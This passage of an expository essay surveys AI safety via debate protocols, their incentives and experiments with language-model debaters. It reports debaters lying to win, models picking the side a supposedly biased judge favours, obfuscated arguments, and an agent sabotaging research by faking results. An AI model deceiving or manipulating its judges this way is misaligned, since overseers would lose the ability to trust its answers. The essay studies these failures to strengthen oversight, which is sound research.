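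The designers first pick two claims, A and B, which may have nothing to do with each other. Claim A might be that Bali is the best destination for a certain traveller, and claim B that there are 78,498 primes below a million. The game has four roles in two teams:

| Role | Task | Team |
|---|---|---|
| AD | Defends claim A | Alice |
| BC | Criticises the defence of claim B | Alice |
| BD | Defends claim B | Bob |
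| AC | Criticises the defence of claim A | Bob |

Each team builds a case for its own claim and attacks the other's, as in OpenAI's 2019 rules. The judge decides which team did better. Alice can win if her case for Bali holds up well or if she finds a serious flaw in Bob's case about primes.

Since the claims are unrelated, they are very unlikely to be the same, and neither debater takes an answer away from the other. If the designers assign the claims at random, both debaters have the same expected win rate before they learn which claim they will get. Demski thought this solved the problem completely.

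Both claims can also be true, so the rules no longer force anyone to defend a falsehood. How often a debater defends one anyway depends on the claims. If half of them are true and the designers pick them independently, both are true in a quarter of debates, both are false in another quarter, and one is false in the remaining half. That averages one false claim per debate, the same as with assigned yes/no sides.

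Even if the designers used mostly true claims, a critic would still have a reason to mislead. If Bob has to criticise a sound case for a true claim, a misleading criticism may win him the debate. If he says nothing, he can rely only on the defence of his own claim.

The verdicts are also weaker evidence of which claims are true. Suppose a true claim beats a false one 80 percent of the time, and two true claims or two false claims are evenly matched. If half of all claims are true, a debater defending a true claim wins 65 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent in the yes/no debate. In half of the debates, both claims are true or both are false, so the verdict can't separate a true claim from a false one.

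### Comparing answers to different questions

Rohin Shah agreed that the basic argument for the safety of debate depends on two equally matched players who gain by finding flaws in each other's arguments, and doesn't depend much on whether they answer the same question. But he thought a shared question makes the answers meaningfully easier to compare, though comparing them may still be hard.

Demski thought ordinary debate already had this difficulty. On a question about large-scale irrigation, one debater might discuss the flow of water and the other who should benefit from state-funded works, and it may be hard to tell whether their answers conflict. When the debaters argue separate claims, the judge doesn't need to know whether they conflict, and only has to rank the two cases by how convincing they are.

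Shah's point matters most for this ranking. If two debaters disagree about the number of primes, evidence against one total can directly support the other, but a flaw in the case for Bali is no evidence about primes. The judge also has to weigh a small gap in a mathematical argument against a small gap in travel advice, and the debater with the easier claim may win without arguing better. The designers could correct for this by running a second debate in which the debaters swap claims.

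Kosoy didn't think separate questions would stop a judge from growing complacent when the answers are usually good. Designers can limit this by making half the claims false, but then some debaters have to defend false claims. If 90 percent of claims were true, both debaters would have true claims in 81 percent of debates, but the judge would have good reason to believe almost any claim.

### Getting an answer from a system that only defends claims

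A system trained on separate claims can defend and criticise claims, but it has not learned to answer questions. Garrabrant's solution is to have it defend a claim that refers to its own defence. For example, the user might claim that, to build a rocket, they will follow the first suggestion the system makes while defending this claim. The system has to make a suggestion to defend the claim, and the critic can attack that suggestion without offering another.

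In another, less safe example from Demski's account, the user claims that the system will convince them that the first forecast it mentions for tomorrow's weather is the best one. This claim is true whenever the system convinces the user, even if the forecast is wrong. A safer claim would be that the first forecast the system mentions is the most accurate one available, because the critic could then defeat the claim by showing that the forecast is poor.

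The same device works for yes/no debates. A reader's comment on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues credits Garrabrant with an example in which the user asks whether to eat whatever the debater thinks they should eat tonight. The debaters argue for yes and no, but the user wants the name of a dish.

A reply from the OpenAI side raised a difficulty about meaning. Under their rules, a question means what its writer would have said it meant at the time. The writer couldn't have said whether the question was about potatoes, because they didn't yet know what the debater would recommend. But they could have said that it would be about potatoes if the debater recommended potatoes. The reply suggested that this might be enough, as long as the question referred to only one debater's beliefs.

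These claims let the system choose its answer again, so the designers would have to include them in training if they wanted it to learn to choose well. A system trained only on fixed claims would have practised arguing for whatever it was given. Unlike a free-answer debater, it would have been rewarded for noticing a better answer only when it could use that answer to criticise its opponent.

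## Debate protocols that keep the roles unequal

In Garrabrant's game, each team defends one claim and criticises the other team's. The main theoretical protocols since 2023 use only half of that game, in which Alice defends a single claim and Bob tests it without having to defend a rival answer. These protocols are designed to reward honesty in each role, so that Alice does best by defending true claims and Bob does best by testing them properly. They are not designed to give both roles the same expected win rate.

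### What the defender's win rate measures

Suppose 70 percent of the claims in a set of debates are true. If honest play always wins, Alice wins when her claim is true and loses when it is false, so she wins 70 percent of the time. More generally, if t is the share of true claims, c her win rate on true claims and s her win rate on false ones, she wins

tc + (1 − t)s

of her debates. With honest play winning every time, c is 1 and s is 0, which leaves t. If Alice may choose her claim, she will choose a true one whenever she can and win nearly always.

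Neither figure is a fault in itself, and equal win rates would be a bad sign here. If 70 percent of claims are true and Alice wins only half her debates, a true claim loses in at least 20 percent of all debates.

A 70 percent win rate for Alice doesn't prove that the judge is good either, because a judge who ruled for her 70 percent of the time whether or not her claim was true would produce the same rate. To distinguish a good judge from this one, the designers have to measure c and s separately, on questions whose answers they already know.

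Unequal roles also needn't distort training, because the model learns from differences in reward between the moves available in the same role. If Alice wins 95 percent of the time with true claims and 60 percent with false ones, she is the favourite either way, but choosing a true claim still raises her win rate by 35 percentage points.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define success separately for each role. Alice argues that the answer to a yes/no question is yes, and Bob disputes it. Her expected payoff is the probability that the judge accepts her claim, and his is one minus that probability. The protocol has to meet two conditions:

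- If the claim is true, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- If the claim is false, an honest Bob keeps Alice's probability of winning down to s or less, whatever she does.

Since c must be above one half and s below it, whoever argues for the correct answer has the larger expected payoff, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. "Doubly-efficient" means that the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs far less.

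In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her working, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If her conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by redoing the work. If her working contains no mistake, Bob still has to name a step, but the judge checks it and rejects his accusation. Here c is 1 and s is 0, so Alice wins exactly as often as her claims are true.

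Human judges don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for uncertain judgments. In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. She leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods, and estimates that three quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob challenges this, the designers ask human raters whether they see the flaw. Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob has no objection to any step, he can let Alice finish.

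For this version they prove that c is at least 3/5 and s at most 2/5, provided that small shifts in the raters' opinions can't change the conclusion much. If 70 percent of claims are true and the win rates sit exactly at these limits, Alice wins

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54 percent

of single debates. That looks fairer than 70 percent, but only because the verdicts are less accurate. The designers can improve them by repeating each debate and taking the majority. Over 101 independent debates, a true claim that wins 60 percent of the time gets the majority about 98 percent of the time, and Alice's overall win rate rises to 69 percent. More accurate verdicts therefore make these two roles less equal.

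Alice can also propose the solution herself. A researcher might ask whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice would write a plan, justify it and carry it out. Bob looks for mistakes in her plan and doesn't need one of his own, so he loses nothing when she chooses hers. After training, the debate still runs, but without human judges, and the user trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. In Hubinger's proposal, the user also takes the first debater's answer but ignores the second debater.

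The drawback is that Alice has to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, given enough time. For a large software project or a long contract, the argument could be very long.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* returns to arguments that the debaters break down as they go, and changes Bob's role so that Alice gains nothing from a mistake neither of them can find. Alice, the prover, answers yes or no and splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether his probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this until the judge can settle the remaining subclaim directly.

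At the last step, Alice's reward is the gap between the judge's answer and Bob's probability, counted as positive if she correctly said whether his estimate was too high or too low and negative if she didn't. If Bob says 0.6, Alice calls that too low, and the judge finds the subclaim true, Alice gains 0.4 and Bob loses 0.4. If she had called it too high, she would have lost 0.4. Earlier steps work similarly but compare Bob's latest estimates with his previous ones.

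An example of obfuscation shows the protocol's effect most clearly. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two different large primes. She divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can learn from a standard test that the number isn't prime, but neither can find a factor. Under the older rules, Bob would have to guess which range contains one, and he would be wrong nine times out of ten.

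Bob, as the estimator, can say that each range has a 90 percent chance of containing no factor, and also that one of the ten certainly contains one. If Alice picks a range at random and calls 90 percent too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. When neither debater can locate a flaw, the rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore favour Bob, whereas the older rules favoured Alice.

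The guarantee is for a Stackelberg equilibrium. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and plays the best response. At equilibrium, the leader has chosen the strategy that gives it the best result once the follower has responded.

Alice leads in prover-estimator debate by committing to a strategy for every debate, in practice a trained network, and Bob adapts to it. In a zero-sum game, this can only help Bob. For example, a player who commits to always playing rock will lose to paper. Leading is different from answering first. Answering first was an advantage in the earlier games because a ban on copying kept Bob from giving the best answer once Alice had given it. Bob doesn't need to give an answer in prover-estimator debate, so Alice doesn't get that advantage.

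Alice has to lead because the proof constructs Bob's strategy from hers, using somewhat more computation, so hers must be fixed first. For training, the paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy.

The payoffs depend on how sensitive Alice's argument is to errors in its subclaims and on d, the number of levels in the breakdown. If Alice is honest, can answer all the subclaims, and makes an argument whose sensitivity is at most ρ, her average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 0.125 when ρ and d are both 2. A Bob who responds well can hold any Alice to roughly this amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, or about 0.10 in this example if she is right 80 percent of the time.

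When training succeeds, Alice averages about 0.125 and Bob about minus 0.125, so the designers can use her average to check whether training has worked. If they gave Bob a handicap to make the roles equal, they would have to subtract it before making this check.

This guarantee is an average over questions. At an approximate equilibrium, Alice correctly answers a fraction of them greater than 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small tolerance that the designers set. If ε is 1 percent, she is right on more than 95 percent of questions, but the guarantee doesn't limit which ones she gets wrong. A model could lie about every question on one topic and still meet the condition if that topic made up 4 percent of the total.

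The main theorem was also wrong in the original version because of how that version defined sensitivity. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

### Checking one paper out of sixty

Li and colleagues' protocol works for the same class of problems but gives Bob a simpler job. Alice answers yes or no, splits the problem into subclaims and states which of them are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument, and the process repeats. At the end, the judge answers the last subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

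One example is an AI agent that makes a statistical assumption in a social science study. Everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if a majority of the published papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 60 papers, and Alice says that 40 of them do. If there is no such majority, at most 30 do, so at least 10 of her 40 claims are false. Bob picks one of the 40 at random and has at least a 1/4 chance of catching her in a lie. Over ten independent picks, his chance of catching her at least once is at least about 94 percent.

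If Alice had said that 31 of the 60 papers supported the assumption, a single false claim among them would overturn the majority, and Bob would have only a 1 in 31 chance of picking it. The rules let him reject such an argument for being too sensitive, even if it is true. An honest Alice therefore loses some debates. If every argument for the correct answer is this fragile on a fifth of the questions, she wins only 80 percent of the time.

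The chance of catching a lie shrinks as the argument gets deeper. With a 1/4 chance at each of three levels, Bob catches a lying Alice in at least 1 of every 64 debates. She may still win the other 63, while an honest Alice wins all 64, so detecting the difference in training would take many single debates. If the designers instead repeat each debate 200 times and count one proven lie as a loss, Bob beats a lying Alice about 96 percent of the time. The judge answers 200 questions, compared with 216,000 if each subclaim had 60 parts and the judge checked every branch.

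Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does, so it doesn't matter who commits first. Alice doesn't have to predict Bob's response, and Bob can use the same sampling method against every Alice. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning estimates depend on Alice's strategy. Li and colleagues' guarantee also holds for each question separately, so a model can't safely lie about one small topic.

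Random sampling is not a dominant strategy for Bob in a single debate, however, because he would do better to choose the false paper if he knew which one it was. The claim of dominance holds for the repeated debate, where random sampling already catches a lying Alice nearly every time and extra knowledge can add very little.

Bob also never has to say anything he believes to be false. He calculates how sensitive the argument is and chooses what to check, without claiming that any subclaim is wrong. He loses if Alice is honest, but Demski's complaint that the second debater has to lie doesn't apply to the questions this protocol covers.

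### How the safety case sketch uses these results

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, based its 2025 safety case sketch on guarantees like these. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. The sketch covers an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. Two of its main claims depend on debate theory: that training reaches an approximate equilibrium, and that the agent rarely gives wrong answers at this equilibrium.

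The sketch was written with prover-estimator debate in mind, before that protocol was published. A guarantee that holds only on average is enough because the sketch assumes a setting in which a few wrong answers can't do much damage. In this setting, the agent works in an offline data centre that the company regularly resets, and it continues to be trained while in use.

There is little evidence that training can find the equilibrium. UK AISI notes that Stackelberg equilibria can be computed efficiently in games small enough to write out as a table, but accepts that a debate between neural networks isn't such a game. The protocol of Li and colleagues would strengthen this part of the case, since training would no longer depend on Bob adapting to each new Alice, but a developer would still have to show that training finds the honest strategy.

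The sketch calls its protocol asymmetric only when it describes how much computing power Bob may need compared with Alice. It doesn't discuss how often each role should win or what a judge might conclude from the pattern. But in one of its proposed tests, the developer would freeze Alice, keep training Bob, and measure how far Alice's reward fell. If it hardly fell, that would be some evidence that she had not avoided good strategies during training to stop the developer from reinforcing them. The test depends on the change in her reward, so it would work however unequal the roles were at the start.

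### What is left of the answer-first problem

Alice still answers before Bob in these protocols, but he no longer has to defend a worse answer as a result. The designers want her to win often when her claims are true, so they have no reason to prevent it.

The proofs, though, cover only questions with a right and a wrong answer, or solutions that pass or fail a check. Many questions people ask have better and worse answers. If Alice correctly claims that Alaska is a good destination for a certain traveller, she wins even if Bali would be better. In the 2018 free-answer game, Bob could have beaten her by naming Bali.

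The designers could require Alice to make a stronger claim, that no destination would suit the traveller better than the one she names. Bob could then offer Bali as a counterexample, so Alice would again have to find the best destination. But if she has found it, Bob has no honest objection. He loses if he keeps quiet, so he again has an incentive to lie, this time by naming a plausible destination that he knows is worse. Whether this matters depends on how well the judge compares destinations. The proofs avoid the problem by treating the judge's answer to the last question as correct.

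Another difficulty is that when Alice chooses her own claim, she can pick one that is true and easy to defend but useless to the traveller, such as "Bali is an island". Somebody has to decide what a claim must establish to count as an answer, and none of these protocols provides a rule for that.

All three protocols also represent human judgment as a fixed source of answers, which gives the same reply to the same question, or at least the same probability of each reply, regardless of who won earlier debates. A real judge who sees Alice win nearly every time may start to trust her without checking, as Demski feared would happen with the first debater. UK AISI expects judges' random errors to average out during training and lists systematic errors as an unsolved problem. A habit of siding with the defender would be a systematic error, though the sketch doesn't mention it.

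The designers can address this because the judge answers only the final question and doesn't have to see the rest of the debate. In the example with 60 papers, they could ask the judge whether a given paper is correct and supports the assumption, without revealing what Alice said about it. But Bob picks only from the 40 papers that Alice says support the assumption, so if she is honest the right answer is always yes, and a judge could learn to say yes without reading. Mixing in some of the other 20 papers would give the judge a reason to read each one.

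## Experiments on turn order and on who chooses the answer

The 2018 paper that introduced debate reported an experiment in which the order of moves affected who won. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image and argued for different digits by taking turns to reveal single pixels, four or six in all. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. The judge was a small neural network that saw only the revealed pixels.

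The researchers first trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels. It recognised 59.4 percent of digits from six pixels and 48.2 percent from four. They used a search program instead of trained debaters, and it chose each move by trying out 10,000 continuations of the game against the judge. One debater always defended the true digit, and the other always lied.

In one version, the liar had to declare a digit before the first pixel and stick to it, and the judge chose between the two declared digits. In the other, the liar declared nothing and won if the judge ended up favouring any wrong digit. The honest debater's win rates were:

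| | Honest debater moves first | Honest debater moves second |
|---|---|---|
| Six pixels, digits declared | 87.4% | 90.4% |
| Four pixels, digits declared | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| Six pixels, nothing declared | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| Four pixels, nothing declared | 51.0% | 68.4% |

Moving second gave an advantage of about 3 percentage points when the liar had declared a digit, and 14 to 17 points when it hadn't. The advantage was probably larger without a declaration because an uncommitted liar that moves last can use the final pixel to push the judge towards whichever wrong digit is closest.

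### Strategy stealing

Irving and colleagues explain the advantage of moving second with a strategy-stealing argument. A debater with a plan that wins when it moves first can also win when it moves second, by ignoring its opponent's latest move on each turn.

In the game with four pixels, an honest debater who can win by going first can also win by going second. Its plan for going first is to reveal pixel p, wait for the liar to reveal x, and then reveal a pixel q chosen in response to x. The liar reveals the last pixel, y. If the liar starts instead and reveals x, the honest debater reveals p as planned. The liar then reveals y, which the honest debater ignores, revealing q. The judge sees the same four pixels in both games, so the honest debater wins both. If the liar reveals a pixel that the plan needs, the honest debater can reveal any other pixel and treat that other pixel as the liar's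 move.

Moving second therefore can't hurt a debater who plays perfectly, whether honest or lying, and it may help, because the debater can use the extra information.

The strategy-stealing argument works because the judge looks only at the final set of pixels. A judge who reads a written debate sees the statements in order and may give more weight to the first or the last, so the argument doesn't predict which position is better in a debate between language models.

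The digit experiment measured the advantage of moving first, not of choosing an answer first. The honest debater had to defend the true digit whether it moved first or second, so moving first never let a debater take the better answer. When the liar had to declare a digit, the researchers played out all nine lies for each image and gave the liar the win if any of them succeeded. This put the liar in the same position as Bob when he looks for the answer that does best against Alice's.

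Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them, so an honest debater couldn't point to a gap where an 8 would have a line. On such images, a debater who was free to choose its digit might have done better by lying, but debaters in the experiment didn't have that choice.

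An informal rerun of the digit game, posted online without peer review, did let one debater choose its digit. It picked the one it could defend best, and its opponent only tried to lower the judge's confidence in that digit. The debater chose the true digit for about 95 percent of images, compared with 90 percent when it had no opponent. This is preliminary evidence from one toy problem. The opponent had no digit to defend, so the experiment didn't measure how much a debater gains by taking the best answer first.

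### Turn order in debates between language models

Experiments with language models have given conflicting results about which position is better. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared sequential debates, in which the second debater sees the first one's latest argument before replying, with simultaneous ones. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats, and the researchers took this as a sign that any advantage the second debater gained from having the last word was unimportant.

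I think that goes further than the measurement allows. Suppose the correct side wins 70 percent of simultaneous debates. In sequential debates, it might win 80 percent when it speaks second and 60 percent when it speaks first. If it speaks first in half of them, the judge is still right 70 percent of the time, even though speaking second is a large advantage. To detect such an advantage, researchers have to record wins by position.

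Carro and colleagues found their second debater's advantage this way. Each debater spoke three times, at about 200 words a turn, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate. In a simultaneous debate, the researchers could show the judge the same arguments in both orders and average the verdicts. A turn-order advantage is harder to remove from a sequential debate, because the second speech answers the first and swapping them would make the exchange incoherent. There, they could only run a new debate with the other model opening.

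The simulated debates in *Beyond Inefficiency* favoured the first speaker instead, and a study with human judges does not settle which position has the advantage. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story and name the culprit. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The sides took turns, speaking three times each, so the side that went second had the last word.

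The study mainly examined manipulation, such as adding jargon or padding, which shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. The researchers applied it sometimes to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the other, so this was not a shift towards the truth.

Liu and colleagues' study can't isolate the effect of speaking order because it used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each. The side accusing the real culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so any difference between the pairs might only mean that some stories were easier to solve. Measuring the effect of order would require running every story in both orders.

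Early speakers can also influence the other agents in discussions without a judge. *When Order Matters* (2026) describes groups of one strong and two weaker models that speak in turn and choose an answer by majority. When the strong model spoke first rather than last, it had more influence and the group's answers were more accurate. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), three agents with different political roles debated in all six possible orders. All three began further to the right when the Republican agent spoke first, and further to the left when the Democrat did. This difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. These results may not carry over to debaters rewarded for winning, because they have no reason to adopt an opponent's view.

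Whether the first or second debater has the advantage seems to depend on the judge and the format. Designers therefore can't reuse a handicap from another experiment and would have to measure each position's win rate with their own judge. They might have to measure it again during training, since debaters may learn to use the last word better.

### Letting a debater choose its side

Researchers can measure an answer-first advantage only if they let at least one debater choose its answer. Kenton and colleagues came close to this with open debate, in which only one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer it would pick. When there are only two possible answers, this is the same as letting Alice answer first and forbidding Bob to give the same answer.

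The protagonist had the correct answer on 88 percent of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84 percent of questions without a hidden text, and 71 percent of questions with images. A judge who knew which debater was the protagonist could match these figures by always siding with it. In an assigned-side debate where a coin toss decides who defends the correct answer, always siding with the same debater would be right only half the time.

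Kenton and colleagues compared open debate with a single AI adviser that chooses an answer and argues for it unopposed. When there was an opponent, the judge was much more likely to notice that a chosen answer was wrong, but also somewhat less likely to accept one that was right.

However, the protagonist never chose its answer. Kenton and colleagues reused their assigned-side debates, in which two copies of a model defended opposite answers, and labelled as protagonist the copy whose answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. Both versions contain the same debates and verdicts, so the judge's overall accuracy should be the same. The comparison can't show whether debaters argue differently when they choose their own side. The researchers left to future work a version in which both debaters choose freely and may give the same answer.

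In their debates on moral dilemmas, Carro and colleagues asked one model to choose a side. Before the debate, they gave it a description of the judge, written to suggest that the judge would disagree with the model. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution might read that the judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The opponent then had to defend the side the model didn't choose.

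The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge described to them, even though they had favoured the other side beforehand. By the definition used here, they were lying. Expecting a biased judge was enough to make them lie, without any rule pushing them away from an opponent's answer. The description was false, since the researchers had told the actual judge to be objective. Lying may therefore have lost the models some debates, because they were more persuasive when they defended the side they favoured.

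Irving and colleagues' argument that nobody is forced to lie works only if a debater who is free to choose the best answer also expects that answer to win. A debater who expects the judge to prefer a different answer has the same incentive to lie whether it answers first, second or at the same time as its opponent.

### Self-play with assigned sides

In these experiments, researchers only prompted models to debate, but debate is meant to be a training method. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. They assigned one copy of the model to defend the correct answer and another to defend the wrong answer that human annotators considered most tempting.

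The design kept order and sides from distorting the results. The debaters wrote simultaneously, and the judge saw their arguments in random order. To compare two versions of the model, the researchers had them debate each question twice, swapping sides the second time. A version won if the judge's confidence in it averaged more than 50 percent over the two debates.

They also fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts. Before the fine-tuning, it was overconfident and sided 72 percent of the time with a lone adviser who was right only half the time. The debaters' reward was the judge's confidence in their side, so an overconfident judge would have given them a poor training signal.

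After training, the model won 82.5 percent of its debates against the version it started from. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 test questions. The debaters learned only from the judge's confidence, without seeing the correct answers, so this is early evidence that training debaters to win can also help a judge find the truth.

Each training example compared two speeches for the same side of the same question, and the model learned to prefer the one with the higher reward. A model could become better at defending both Alaska and Bali without learning which to recommend, so the result isn't evidence that debaters learn to choose better answers.

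Arnesen and colleagues also found little sign that replies mattered. The judge was just as accurate after one round, when neither debater had seen the other's argument, as after two. Kenton and colleagues found no significant benefit from extra rounds either. If debaters make little use of what their opponents say, letting one of them reply last won't help it much. This may be another reason Kenton and colleagues found no difference between sequential and simultaneous debates. Both studies used models that are now old, and stronger debaters may get more out of a reply.

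### Training a prover and an estimator

The protocols with unequal roles have had less testing. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover-estimator debate, in which one model splits a claim into subclaims and another estimates the probability of each. They presented the study at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and describe it as the first complete test of the protocol.

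The estimator and the prover both started as copies of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, a very small language model. The questions came from the same collection of short stories that Arnesen and colleagues used. Two commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge. Training lasted up to 100 rounds. The researchers updated the estimator in every round and the prover in every fifth, so that the estimator could adapt to the prover as the theory requires.

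They tracked the accuracy of the estimator's probabilities, the prover's average reward, and how far the prover had moved from its starting model:

- The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, with no clear upward trend.
- The prover's average reward was mostly negative, whereas the theory promises a positive reward to an honest prover that makes stable arguments.
- The prover remained almost identical to its starting model throughout.

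Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did not clearly improve either. The 120-round run with the larger model took four days and used 200 gigabytes of graphics memory.

Guan and Hou's measurements support a weaker conclusion than the one in their abstract, where they write that the agents "converge to degenerate strategies that exploit estimator weaknesses" or settle into uninformative play. The prover hardly changed, so it can't have learned to exploit anything, and Guan and Hou compare it to a fixed policy that sometimes wins by chance. In the one debate they print, the prover's subclaims have little to do with the original claim, and the estimator's probabilities stay close to 50 percent.

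Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale, but they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among its likely causes. They did not measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. The theory assumes a zero-sum game, but they trained the estimator to match the judge's labels for the subclaims, so its reward was not the exact opposite of the prover's.

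The results don't include how often the final answers were correct. The study is therefore evidence that the protocol is hard to train with small models, but it can't show whether a prover that did learn would become honest.

### A test of Demski's prediction

None of these experiments tests Demski's prediction that rules pushing the two answers apart evenly will make both debaters lie, and no other published test has turned up. The researchers assigned the sides in most of the experiments, and at most one debater could choose in the others. The debates between language models also offered only two answers, so when the debaters had to defend different ones, one of them always had the better answer.

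The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a related problem as somewhat underexplored. If both debaters defend wrong answers, the judge has to choose between them in a way that pushes the model in the right direction.

A proper test would need questions with at least three possible answers of known quality, such as science questions with one correct answer, one nearly correct answer and several poor ones. Before training, researchers would record the model's answers with no judge or opponent present, and keep only the questions it answered consistently, as Carro and colleagues did. A debater would count as lying if it defended an answer other than the one it gave in private.

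The researchers would then train copies of the same starting model under three sets of rules:

- Both debaters answer at once and may agree.
- Both debaters answer at once and earn a bonus for giving different answers.
- A coin toss decides who answers first, and the second debater may not copy the first.

The main result would be the share of debates in which both debaters lie. If Demski is right, this share should be clearly higher with the bonus than under the other rules. With the coin toss, about one debater in each debate should be lying. The researchers would have to try bonuses of several sizes, since a small one may have no effect on questions where the judge reliably rejects worse answers.

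They would need to count lies debate by debate. If half of all answers are lies, there may be one liar in every debate, or two in half of the debates and none in the rest. The average is enough only when the two answers always differ, because then at least one debater must be lying. In that case, if 60 percent of answers are lies, both debaters lie in 20 percent of debates.

The researchers would also have to repeat the private questions after training. Suppose the model originally answered Alaska in private but now answers Bali, both in private and in debates. Its debaters would then no longer be lying. If Alaska is the better answer, they would be mistaken and training would still have failed, but not in the way Demski predicted.

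Turn order could affect the results too, because a debater who expects to have the last word may be more willing to defend a weak answer. To prevent this, the debaters could write their arguments simultaneously, as in the study by Arnesen and colleagues. Otherwise, the researchers should randomise the speaking order and report lies and wins for each speaking position.

By the usual statistical standards, the researchers would need about 700 debates under each rule to distinguish a 10 percent rate of double lying from a 15 percent rate. That is a modest number, but the same chance variation in a model's training affects all of its debates. The researchers would therefore have to repeat the training several times under each rule, which would account for most of the cost.
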